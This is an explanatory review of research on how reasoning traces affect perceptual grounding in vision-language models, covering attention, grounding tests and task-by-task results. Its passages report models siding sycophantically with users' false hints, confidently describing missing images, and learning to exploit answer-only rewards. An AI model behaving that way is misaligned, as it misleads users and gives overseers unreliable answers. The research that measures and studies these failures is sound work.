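# Extended reasoning in vision-language models and its effect on perceptual grounding

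## How a vision-language model sees, reasons and answers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text as output. People use these models to read charts and documents, describe photographs, solve geometry problems from a diagram and answer questions about medical scans. Since late 2024, developers have trained many of them to write at length before they answer, as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it can run from a sentence to several thousand words.

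In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning traces improved performance on mathematical and scientific questions but reduced it on counting and locating objects. One suspected reason for the losses is that a long trace weakens perceptual grounding, the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows. Evaluating this explanation requires understanding how the models work and what a given experiment compares.

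### From pixels to image tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software turns into long vectors of numbers. Developers add images by converting them into vectors of the same kind. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists three usual parts of a vision-language model: an image encoder, a fusion module, and a large language model.

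Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL family, which many grounding studies use, follows this plan. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a vision encoder computes features for small patches of the image, and a small network called the merger then compresses each 2×2 block of features into one image token, a vector of the size the language model expects. A 32×32 grid of features becomes 256 image tokens, and a larger picture produces more. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, to preserve both low-level and high-level visual information.

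Other designs differ in ways that affect measurement. Google's open Gemma 4 models let the user choose a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 image tokens, according to the documentation of vLLM, a program for running models. The 12-billion-parameter version has no separate vision encoder. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image out of the token sequence and connects it to the text through separate attention layers, so "attention to image tokens" does not measure quite the same thing in that model.

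A vision-language model cannot recover detail that the image tokens leave out, however long it reasons. It also may not use the detail that they contain. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3.5-27B had to count the blocks of each colour in objects built from coloured blocks. The model got every count right for 3.0 percent of objects, while a small classifier trained on the vectors that enter the language model did so for 65.0 percent.

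### Attention and the growing text

The language model writes one token at a time. At each step it processes everything so far (the image tokens, the question, its own text) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Attention is the operation that carries information from one position in this sequence to another. For the current position the model computes a query vector q, and for each available position j a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The weight on position j is

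w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The current position then receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The model does this many times in parallel, and again in each layer.

Attention weights sum to one, so every new token takes a share. Visual attention, the share that falls on image tokens, therefore tends to shrink as text accumulates. With 280 image tokens, a 50-token question and perfectly even weights, the image would get 85 percent of the attention at the start and 12 percent after a 2,000-token trace. Real weights are far from even, but some decline results simply from adding tokens. A low share does not prove that the image has stopped mattering, since the vectors at text positions carry information that they drew from the image earlier.

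Once a model has written in its reasoning trace that the left bar in a chart is taller, that sentence becomes input to everything it generates afterward, just like the user's question. The model can then build on the observation if it is correct, but any error in it also becomes part of the input.

Let I be an image, Q a question, r a reasoning trace and a an answer. Without a trace, the model draws a from P(a | I, Q). With one, it first draws r from P(r | I, Q) and then a from P(a | I, Q, r). In the simpler formula that Zhu and colleagues give for chain-of-thought reasoning, the answer depends only on the last reasoning step, and the original input enters only through the steps. An actual model still has the image available when it writes its answer, and much of the research on grounding tries to determine how closely the model behaves like the simplified formula anyway.

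### Ways of getting a trace, or avoiding one

The easiest way to get a reasoning trace is to prompt the model for one. Jin and colleagues used prompts such as "Please generate the answer directly" for direct answers, and asked the model to think first in an internal monologue when they wanted step-by-step reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, controlled the format more strictly. For direct answers, Zhang supplied the opening of a reply, up to the bracket before the option letter, and recorded which letter the model assigned the higher probability. For reasoned answers, the model first wrote up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step."

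Developers also train some models to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Qwen3-VL, for example, comes in a Thinking variant trained this way and an Instruct variant trained to follow instructions, usually with short answers. Instruct models sometimes write out steps too, especially on mathematics.

Hybrid models can answer with or without thinking using one set of weights. To train one, Zhipu AI mixed examples with and without thinking, added a special marker to the prompts of those without, and taught the model to leave its trace empty whenever the marker appears (*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, 2025). Gemma 4 also has a switch, and Google's *Thinking mode in Gemma* shows how to turn thinking on for questions about images. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested both separate and hybrid models, running Qwen3-VL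 as pairs of Instruct and Thinking models and Gemma 4 as single models in two modes.

Developers train a Thinking variant in two main steps. They first fine-tune the model on long worked examples so that it learns to produce similar traces. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team used about 30,000 such problems and sampled 16 responses to each, dropping problems that the model almost always got right. Between the two steps, the team also trained smaller models on the outputs of a stronger one, using text-only data.

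When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can get the same reward for guessing correctly from the wording of the question as for reading the diagram. To reduce this risk, the Qwen team removed from the worked examples any mathematics problem that a non-thinking model could solve without the picture. It later added tasks such as counting objects in counter-intuitive images, to correct false expectations.

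### Grounding is not accuracy

Those expectations, called language priors, come from text statistics alone, for instance that bananas are yellow. The problem predates reasoning models. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that early visual question-answering datasets contained many questions that a system could answer from priors alone. Researchers rebalanced the datasets in 2017 and built test sets with shifted priors in 2018, but audits as recent as 2024 still found many such questions in popular benchmarks.

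Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define grounding formally. Take a question, its image, and a second image drawn at random from those that could accompany the same question. Grounding is the average divergence between the model's answer probabilities with the first image and with the second. It is zero exactly when changing the image never changes the answer distribution. (Many papers, Jin and colleagues' among them, use "visual grounding" for something else, namely the task of locating an object in a picture.)

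Ahmed and colleagues also prove that ordinary training may barely penalise a lack of grounding. The best model that uses the image has an expected loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the question Q and image V are known. The best model that ignores the image has an expected loss of H(A | Q). The difference is the information about the answer that the image adds to the question. Suppose a dataset asks whether the banana is yellow, and the answer is yes 95 percent of the time. The best model that ignores the photographs then has an expected loss only 0.29 bits per question higher than that of a perfect model. If the answers were evenly split, the gap would be a full bit.

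A model can score well on a chest X-ray benchmark without seeing the X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the benchmark's public questions, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier vision-language model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote plausible explanations, but neither these nor its answers were grounded in the X-rays, because the model could not take images as input.

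A model can also be well grounded and still be wrong. One that always confuses left and right will change its answer to a left-or-right question whenever someone mirrors the picture, so its answer depends on the image even though it is always wrong.

### Three tests of grounding

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on an image is to remove it. Asadi and colleagues did this with four frontier models on six benchmarks, with extended thinking switched on, and the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy on average. On a separate set of visual questions asked without images, frontier models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time.

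The retention figure needs to be corrected for chance. A model that scores 70 percent on two-way questions with the image and 50 percent without it "keeps" 71 percent of its accuracy, even though random guessing would also score 50 percent. Other experiments that remove the image show larger drops. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy was 57 to 94 percent with the image and 49 to 60 percent without it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the model LLaVA fell from 94 to 50 percent on a set of 300 items because it answered "no" to all of them without an image.

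A high score without the image is mostly evidence about the questions. It shows that the text was enough to reach that score, but not whether the model used the image when it had one. Accuracy also depends on how the prompt is worded. Asadi and colleagues found that it fell when they told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess.

Swapping the image comes closer to the definition of grounding. Zhang drew scenes of two overlapping shapes and paired each with a twin in which the other shape is in front. The "twin image effect" is the model's probability of giving the first image's correct answer when shown that image, minus its probability of giving the same answer when shown the twin. It is 100 points if the answer always matches the image and zero if the image makes no difference. For direct answers from seven open models, the effect ranged from 3.0 to 76.5 points, so answering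 directly doesn't guarantee grounding either.

Experimenters can also swap the image in the middle of the reasoning. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers. They let the model reason about the first image, replaced it with the second, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the reasoning, and let the model continue. They then measured how much accuracy dropped compared with answering about the second image from scratch. The test requires inserting text into the model's unfinished output, so Shi and colleagues used only open models.

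This kind of image-swap test measures whether the image still has influence once the reasoning text exists. A model that follows its trace after the swap may have read the first image well, and Zhang points out that a coherent reasoner should follow its own text. Shi and colleagues run the model on the new image together with the old text. The swap experiment in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaces only the stored attention vectors at the image positions and keeps those at the text positions, which come from the run on the original image. Information from that image can therefore survive the swap, so results from the two procedures are not interchangeable.

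The remaining test puts text in conflict with the image. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of conflict. They test the effect of the language prior with unusual images and neutral questions, and the effect of a misleading prompt by asserting something false about an ordinary image. A third level combines an unusual image with a prompt that reinforces the prior. Their score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and resistance, 2·Acc·R / (Acc + R), where R is the share of answers that differ from the one the text suggests. When every wrong answer is the suggested one, R equals accuracy, so the score also equals accuracy and adds no information.

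A model that fails on the misleading prompts may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly and deferred to the user. Thinking does not reliably prevent either error, and the Thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly worse on this benchmark than the Instruct variant.

### What a comparison holds fixed

Reports that "thinking" helps or harms may rest on any of three comparisons, and studies often run them together.

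Giving one model two prompts holds the weights, image and question fixed, but the prompt wording and output format still vary along with the reasoning. Format alone can have a large effect. When Zhang replaced the trace with neutral filler of the same length, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points because the filler shifted the models' preference among option letters. Ending the model's turn after the filler brought all eight models to within 2.3 points of direct answering. The two-prompt comparison also has limited generality, because a model trained for short answers may write poorer traces than one trained to reason.

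Sibling checkpoints, such as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, share an architecture, a size and their pretraining. They differ in their fine-tuning data, their final weights and how much text they generate. If the Thinking model does worse, the reasoning trace may be responsible, or fine-tuning may have changed how the model handles images whether or not it writes a trace. The gap also varies between pairs, so a single pair is weak evidence about thinking in general. On a measure of visual re-examination in *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), the Thinking variant trailed by 28 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and by 4 for Kimi-VL-A3B, a model from another developer.

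Studies that switch one hybrid model between thinking and non-thinking modes often change other settings at the same time. The design otherwise looks like the cleanest, because the weights stay the same and the model has been trained in both behaviours. Qwen's own evaluation of Qwen3.5-0.8B set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.6 for most benchmarks in thinking mode and 0.7 in non-thinking mode, and other sampling settings differed too. The block-counting study combined thinking mode with prompts that broke each task into steps, while its non-thinking condition used short prompts without those steps, so a difference between the two could come from the mode, the prompt or both.

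## Which visual tasks gain from thinking and which lose

Jin and colleagues compared direct answering with step-by-step reasoning on the widest range of tasks. They tested 14 models that had not been trained to reason at length, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1. They prompted each model to answer the same questions both directly and after thinking. Averaged over the models, thinking first raised scores by 6.1 points on mathematics, 4.9 on questions about several images, and 2.9 on science. It lowered scores by 4.8 points on counting objects, 4.6 on drawing a box around a described object, and 3.3 on questions that combine a picture with general knowledge.

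Two of their sample answers illustrate the difference. A geometry problem shows four angles along a straight line, labelled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, and asks for x. Answering directly, Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked 168. When it reasoned first, it set the sum of the angles equal to 180 degrees, solved for x and got the correct answer, 144. It needed only the four labels from the picture. In a counting question with nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a numbered list of seven and then answered seven.

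These averages are less reliable than they look. Most tasks had 200 questions, so a loss of 4.8 points is about ten questions per model. Jin and colleagues sampled one response per question, with some randomness. Averaging over 14 models evens out that randomness, but every model was tested on the same 200 questions, and all the counting questions came from one synthetic dataset. In both conditions, the box-drawing prompts also included a mistaken instruction to give the letter of an answer option as well as coordinates, although the task has no options.

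On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to do better with reasoning, while smaller ones often did worse. But even a large model can get a puzzle wrong with reasoning that it gets right without it. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, it correctly gave 3 as the missing number in a hexagon. When allowed to reason, it tried sums of opposite numbers, then averages, then sums again, and answered 8.

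### Spatial questions

Spatial questions ask where things are, how far away they are or how a scene would look from elsewhere. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from three families on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks of such questions. They ran each model under two system prompts, which differed only in whether they told the model to write out its thinking first. All eight did worse with the thinking prompt, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. The paper reports an average loss of 3 percent, though the eight differences it plots average 2.3 points.

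Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Its largest drop was 7.7 points, on the 3D half of CV-Bench, which tests depth and distance. It gained 1.7 points on another benchmark of 3D questions and 0.6 points on a multi-image benchmark. Kancheti and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and repeated the runs on open models three times, so sampling noise is a smaller concern here than in the 12-task comparison.

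A bigger worry is that the prompt for the condition without thinking did not ask for reasoning but did not forbid it either. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which lost only 0.6 points, may well have reasoned under both prompts. The same may be true of the five OpenAI models in the study, whose scores changed little between prompts. The thinking prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 0.5 points and lowered GPT-5's by 0.7.

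Small averages like these can hide large movements in both directions, as the block-counting study shows. It compared thinking and non-thinking modes for 12 open models on 13 tasks, most of them about computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 blocks. Four tasks moved a lot:

| Task | Without thinking | With thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many different colours does the object have? | 27.1% | 41.0% | +13.9 |
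| Does the object fit in a given container? | 58.8% | 72.6% | +13.8 |
| How many floors are visible? | 55.8% | 48.4% | −7.4 |
| How many blocks are there in total? | 29.2% | 20.2% | −8.9 |

The 95 percent intervals for all four changes exclude zero, but the mean change across all 13 tasks was only 0.9 points. Attempts to list the exact number of blocks of every colour rarely succeeded, at 0.7 percent without thinking and 1.0 percent with it.

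Part of the gains may come from the step-by-step prompts used with thinking mode. The losses may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers capped reasoning at 1,024 tokens, which cut some traces off before they reached a conclusion. Raising the cap did not reverse the loss on total block count in the two models they tested. The thinking version of one model, Kimi-VL-A3B, failed on several tasks, and excluding it reduces the loss on total blocks from 8.9 to 6.9 points.

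The study also found a loss that may have little to do with perception. When models judged whether an object's silhouette was symmetrical, their accuracy fell from 58.2 to 55.4 percent with thinking. A program that always answers "false" scores 58.0 percent. Macro-averaged F1, which weights the two possible answers equally, rose slightly, from 0.398 to 0.430. The models seem to have moved away from giving the same answer nearly every time, which lowered their accuracy without making their perception worse. The drop is also small enough to be noise.

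### Reasoning-trained models and their backbones

Since ordinary models may reason poorly when prompted to, several studies compare reasoning-trained models with their backbones, the models that developers started from.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning-trained models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. It used five benchmarks for hallucination, which here means reporting things that the image does not show. The reasoning-trained models did worse overall at both sizes tested, 3 and 7 billion parameters, by margins that varied with the training recipe. The paper shows these results in radar charts, so the size of each gap is hard to read exactly.

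They also built a test with 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions, and reported exact scores for nine reasoning-trained models. The scores of the six 7-billion-parameter models show no trade-off between perception and reasoning. Instead, some training runs produced better models than others. R1-OneVision-7B came last on both halves, with 55.7 percent on perception and 44.2 percent on reasoning, while MM-Eureka-7B scored 62.0 and 54.0.

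Kancheti and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on their spatial benchmarks, using eight reasoning-trained models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The backbone averaged 62.7 percent without the thinking prompt, and seven of the eight reasoning models scored lower, by widely varying margins. Two trailed by less than 0.2 points, four by between 1.5 and 4 points, and R1-Onevision by almost 16.

Their figures also separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the training. The untrained backbone scored 59.7 percent when prompted to think, and six of the eight reasoning models beat that, so the training made most of them better at answering after a trace. But for most of the eight, it did not make up for what the backbone lost by writing a trace.

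Dropping the thinking prompt changed little for seven of the eight reasoning-trained models. Six improved, by at most 1.9 points, and one got slightly worse. The eighth, GThinker, lost 23 points because it kept producing malformed reasoning traces unprompted. R1-Onevision rose only from 46.9 to 47.8 percent. If it answered directly under that prompt, nearly all of its deficit comes from fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues report a result consistent with this. When they kept the reasoning format but left the trace empty, reasoning-trained models got worse on perception as well as on reasoning.

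Reasoning training looks better on a broader mix of tasks. Jin and colleagues found that five open reasoning models improved modestly on average over the models they were built from. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking improved much more, beating Gemini-2.0-Flash by 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles. They suspect the open models gained less because they were trained too heavily on mathematics. That is plausible, but Google has not published enough about Gemini's training for anyone to check.

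### Inventing a scene for a blank image

Besides measuring accuracy, Kancheti and colleagues tested grounding by replacing every image with a plain grey one and adding the option "Cannot determine from the image", which they counted as the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4 percent of the time without the thinking prompt and 43.4 percent with it. The prompt lowered the rate by 17.5 points for InternVL3-8B and by 52.8 points for LLaVA-v1.6. The eight reasoning-trained models chose the option between 5.6 and 47.7 percent of the time.

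One of them, ViGoRL, had to locate a cave relative to some trees. Its trace placed the cave entrance, with coordinates, at the bottom of the grey rectangle and concluded that the cave was below the trees.

Fine-tuning cannot explain the drop in the three ordinary models, since only the prompt changed. However, a model that invents a scene when there is nothing to see may still read real photographs well, and the test doesn't show that such invention caused the losses on ordinary spatial questions. Models trained with rewards for picking the correct option may also have learned that declining to choose never earns a reward.

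### Picture puzzles that gain

The best evidence that thinking helps comes from *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025), a set of picture puzzles with four options each. In Level 1, the model picks the patch or scene that completes a partly hidden photograph. In Level 2, it picks the photograph missing from a 3×3 grid, where a rule governs the colour, number or orientation of the objects in each row. In Level 3, several of these properties vary at once. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with thinking or, for GPT-5, at low and high reasoning effort.

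| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9 → 29.2 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 25.2 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2 → 28.2 | 24.1 → 37.2 | 23.5 → 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6 → 31.2 | 28.3 → 46.8 | 24.0 → 31.4 |
| GPT-5 (low → high) | 31.4 → 32.6 | 47.0 → 49.8 | 32.9 → 34.4 |

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues conclude that thinking helps every model at every level, and their results support this except for MiMo-VL at Level 3, whose score did not change. The open models' gains of 12 to 19 points at Level 2 are among the largest in this literature. If anything, the scoring disadvantaged thinking, because a model that looped until it ran out of space got no credit.

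However, the open models scored between 23 and 28 percent without thinking, and guessing scores 25 percent. Their scores had almost no room to fall, so this benchmark can show thinking helping but can hardly show it hurting. Spatial benchmarks on which the backbone starts at 75 or 85 percent can show both. The prompts also told the models which property to watch and, where relevant, what kind of rule to expect, so the models had something specific to reason about. The Qwen3-VL rows probably compare Instruct with Thinking variants, not one model in two modes.

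### A model family that loses

In *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse for InternVL3.5. They tested its 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions on pictures of celebrity faces and printed words, with and without thinking. In one task, the model is given a photograph of a face and must identify which cell of a 2×2 collage contains the same photograph. Thinking cut the 8B model's accuracy on this task from 81.8 to 29.3 percent, and the 14B model's from 98.5 to 89.3 percent.

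The researchers ran three tasks on faces and words, using original, altered and heavily stylised images, for a total of 18 conditions. The 8B model did worse with thinking in all 18. With thinking, the 14B model did worse in ten, better in seven, and the same in one.

Poor perception cannot explain all of this. On a four-way task that involves matching a face to a copy of it, the 8B model scored 18.8 percent without thinking and 4.0 percent with it. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. A score of 4 percent suggests that the model often failed to produce a usable answer, perhaps because it never stopped reasoning. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues give that explanation for some of the below-chance scores on their benchmark.

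The 14B model's results vary too widely to show that thinking generally helps or hurts. In one task, the model receives the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth in one picture and has to mark them in another. Thinking raised its score by 35.6 points when the second picture was an original photograph and lowered it by 41.2 points when the picture was a stylised version. The study is good evidence that thinking can severely hurt a particular model's performance on a simple visual task, but it covers thinking in only one model family, which may be unusual. In *VisRes Bench*, the 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5 scored within two points of chance at every level, while other small models run with thinking scored well above chance at Level 2.

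### Do the gains come from steps that can be written down?

The usual explanation for this pattern is that thinking helps when the intermediate steps can be put into words. Words can capture an equation, a list of colours, or a comparison of an object's length, width and height with those of a box, but not the exact arrangement of a dozen blocks seen from two sides. Jin and colleagues give a related explanation for their results, that mathematics and science gain because most of the work is text once the model has taken in the picture. On questions about several images, they observed models describing each image in turn and then reasoning over the descriptions.

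Malagurski Törtei and colleagues rewrote their picture puzzles as text, so that a grid cell became a phrase such as "3 blue globes". GPT-5 solved 85.0 percent of Level 2 and 66.0 percent of Level 3 puzzles in this form, compared with 49.8 and 34.4 percent from the pictures at high reasoning effort. It could evidently apply many of the rules when given the contents of the cells, and lost much of its accuracy in reading those contents from the photographs.

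GPT-5's success on the puzzles depended heavily on which properties it could read from the image. Shown a grid and asked about a single cell, it named the colour correctly 97.6 percent of the time and the number of objects 94.2 percent, but the orientation only 49.6 percent. Its puzzle scores follow the same order. With thinking, it solved 96 percent of the grids in which each row shares a colour, 61 percent when the rows share a count, and 22 percent when they share an orientation. "Facing left" is as easy to write as "red", so the model has to read the property correctly from the image as well as be able to put it into words.

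Jin and colleagues found a similar gap within mathematics and logic problems. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to split problems into sub-questions, some requiring the picture and others only calculation or inference from text. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions, and accuracy on these tracked success on the whole problem more closely. In the block-counting study, researchers read 65 reasoning traces by hand and found a misreading of the scene in 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer. A misreading does not necessarily cause the wrong answer, but a model that starts from a wrong description has little chance of correcting it by reasoning further.

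Counting is the hardest case for the explanation. Objects are as easy to list as colours, yet Jin and colleagues found a loss in counting objects, while the block-counting study found a large gain in counting colours. Apart from the step-by-step prompts, simple arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose a model lists nine objects and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The whole list is then right only 63 percent of the time. Writing out the list improves accuracy if the model's immediate estimate is right less often than that, and lowers it if the estimate is right more often. Direct answers on the number of colours were right only 27.1 percent of the time, so even an imperfect list could help.

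But a low starting score does not guarantee a gain. Direct answers on the total number of blocks were about as poor, at 29.2 percent, and thinking made them worse. To count the blocks, the model has to track ones that look alike across two views and decide which it has already counted, and a written list doesn't make that easier.

Thinking can lower scores even on visual tasks that are highly verbal or take many steps. Scores fell 3.3 points on questions that rely on general knowledge, which are about as verbal as visual questions get. Many of these questions require only recognizing one thing and recalling one fact. One sample question shows an advertisement with tennis players and asks for a famous man associated with the sport. Gemini-2.0-Flash gave the same answer, John McEnroe, with and without a reasoning trace. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.3 points when told to think on MindCube, a spatial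 benchmark that requires a model to combine several views of a scene.

Model size explains only some of the differences. On the picture puzzles, the 30B version of Qwen3-VL gained more from thinking than the 4B version at every level, which agrees with what Jin and colleagues saw on logic puzzles. On spatial benchmarks, size made no visible difference. The thinking prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 2.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 3.0 at 7 billion and 2.6 at 72 billion, and the largest drop was in a 38-billion-parameter model. A bigger language model may be better at completing a long inference without being better at judging which of two chairs is closer.

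Most of the results fit the view that thinking helps when a model can read the relevant facts reliably, one at a time, and then needs substantial reasoning to combine them. However, this view was formed after the results were known, and none of these studies varied how readable the facts were independently of how much reasoning was needed to combine them. The results on Level 1 of the picture puzzles also fit this view poorly. Deciding which patch continues a ceiling's texture involves very little that a model can put into words, yet the three open models still gained between 5 and 8 points from thinking.

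## Reasoning when the text contradicts the image

A model that reasons before answering can use that reasoning to check the image or to justify an answer it was already likely to give. According to the rationalisation hypothesis, thinking models often do the latter when text and image disagree. On this account, the model leans toward an answer based on its priors or the user's statements, writes out reasons for it, and gives a final answer that matches the image less well than an immediate answer would have.

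Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user against the evidence. In one example from *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark of misleading hints about images, two models correctly counted three soccer players in a picture but changed their answer to two when the prompt suggested two. Models can follow false hints and language priors without writing any trace, so a thinking model that follows them is evidence for the hypothesis only if the trace makes the problem worse.

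### One pair of models on V-FAT

Wang and colleagues base this claim on their V-FAT benchmark. They built its 4,026 multiple-choice and open-ended questions from about 800 image samples in two older collections of pictures that defy common sense. Level 1 questions use atypical pictures, Level 2 questions use false prompts, and Level 3 questions combine the two.

The Visual Robustness Score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and trap avoidance. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.75 and falls into the trap on 20 percent of questions. Its trap avoidance is 0.80, and its score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80), or about 0.77. With the same accuracy, the score would be 0.86 if the model never fell into the trap and 0.75 if all its errors were trap answers. The score therefore follows accuracy closely, and mistakes of any kind can lower it.

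The two variants of Qwen3-VL-8B compare as follows, in percent correct:

| Questions | Instruct | Thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, atypical image | 80.13 | 75.83 | −4.3 |
| Multiple choice, false prompt | 77.15 | 73.84 | −3.3 |
| Multiple choice, both | 74.17 | 74.50 | +0.3 |
| Multiple choice, average | 77.15 | 74.72 | −2.4 |
| Open-ended, atypical image | 70.53 | 67.72 | −2.8 |
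| Open-ended, false prompt | 48.34 | 44.70 | −3.6 |
| Open-ended, both | 61.59 | 59.93 | −1.7 |
| Open-ended, average | 60.15 | 57.28 | −2.9 |

The average robustness score fell from 0.75 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues call this a "reasoning trap". They suggest that the Thinking variant uses its trace to reason toward its own expectations or the user's false claim, and that thinking may amplify the effect of misleading prompts.

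The breakdown by level doesn't fit well with the explanation that thinking amplifies misleading prompts, which predicts the smallest loss where no prompt is misleading. On multiple-choice questions, the loss is largest in that case, and it disappears when a false prompt and an atypical image push in the same direction. The open-ended questions fit slightly better, since their largest loss comes with a false prompt on an ordinary image. But those questions ask the model to explain the scene under the false premise, so a model that accepts the premise may be following instructions.

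The three levels do not form a scale of increasing pressure either. Gemini-3-Flash scored 92.1 percent on multiple choice at Level 1 and 95.4 percent at Level 3. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also did better on atypical pictures when the prompt made a false claim about them, perhaps because the claim draws attention to the unusual detail.

All of these differences are small relative to the sampling error. Dividing 4,026 items over six cells gives 671 each, but eleven of the twelve cell percentages for this pair are multiples of 1/302, which suggests that each cell holds only about 302 questions. The largest loss, 4.3 points, would then be 13 answers. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95 percent margin for that loss would be about ±6.6 points, or ±4.4 with 671 questions. Both variants answered the same questions, which narrows the margin. With 302 questions, it would be about ±4.3 points if exactly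 one variant was right on 15 percent of them. The pattern across levels is just as uncertain, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis either.

The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and their fine-tuning differs. Wang and colleagues report no analysis of the traces, so the idea that the reasoning leads toward a favoured answer is a guess. Their tables give no trap rates for the pair, which would show whether the additional errors were trap answers. They call for closer study of how different kinds of reasoning affect these failures.

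### Familiar things with one detail changed

A cleaner way to test for language priors is to alter a familiar thing and ask a neutral question about it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of the strongest models at the time this way. The images included birds with a third leg, mammals with a fifth leg, and an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, as well as altered flags, chessboards and optical illusions. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered ones, their counting accuracy averaged 17.05 percent, and 75.70 percent of their answers matched the familiar fact, which accounts for roughly nine in ten of the wrong answers.

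Three of the five models (Gemini-2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) were thinking models, and the other two (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1) ran without thinking. The best, o4-mini, reached only 20.25 percent accuracy, so thinking did not stop these models from relying on their priors. It is hard to conclude more, because the models also differ in developer, size and training, and accuracy was so low that any harm from thinking would be hard to detect. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40 percent as traces got longer and then declined. This is a correlation across answers, and difficult pictures may produce longer traces.

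Several results from Vo and colleagues show that text and context contribute to the errors. Writing the subject's name on the altered image lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, while masking the background raised it by 21 points. But the models also missed the odd cell in invented grids of dots or tally marks, where they had no familiar fact to recall. Some of the failures may therefore come from not noticing a small irregularity, such as a fifth leg, rather than from noticing it and rationalising it away.

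*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also found that the models' wrong answers about altered images often match their prior expectations. Showing the models the original image next to the altered one often helped when the change was easy to compare, as with counts and layouts. This again suggests that the models can miss changes they are able to detect.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* takes the opposite view, that models do see the unusual detail and that the prior suppresses it. For *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026), researchers sampled repeated answers from three models on pictures that contradict common sense. Moving from one sample to eight raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points. They also measured "prior-lock", the chance that all k answers are the expected one. If p of n sampled answers give the expected answer, this is

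C(p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It fell by 14 to 18 points between one sample and eight.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers alone. A model that cannot detect the detail could depart from the expected answer at random and hit on the correct one 10 percent of the time. Over eight independent samples, it would be right at least once 57 percent of the time, a gain of 47 points over a single sample. To show that the model detects the detail, one would need to show that it departs from the expected answer more often when the detail is present than when it is absent.

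*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) gives the clearest examples of the process the hypothesis describes. It compares prompts that ask for the answer first with prompts that ask for reasoning first. In one example, a model correctly judges a statement about a picture of biryani when it answers first. When it reasons first, it still recognises the star anise in the picture, but rejects the statement based on what is typical of the regional cuisine. In another, the model abandons a correct answer because it decides that "most prominent" must refer to surface area.

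In both cases the model kept its interpretation of the image and changed its interpretation of the question. A grounding test that only checks whether a model can report the star anise would miss this change. The paper examines three such reversals and reports that its quantitative results are consistent with them. Hand-picked reversals show that the process can happen, but not how often it does, or how often reasoning before answering prevents a wrong answer.

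### False captions and false opening lines

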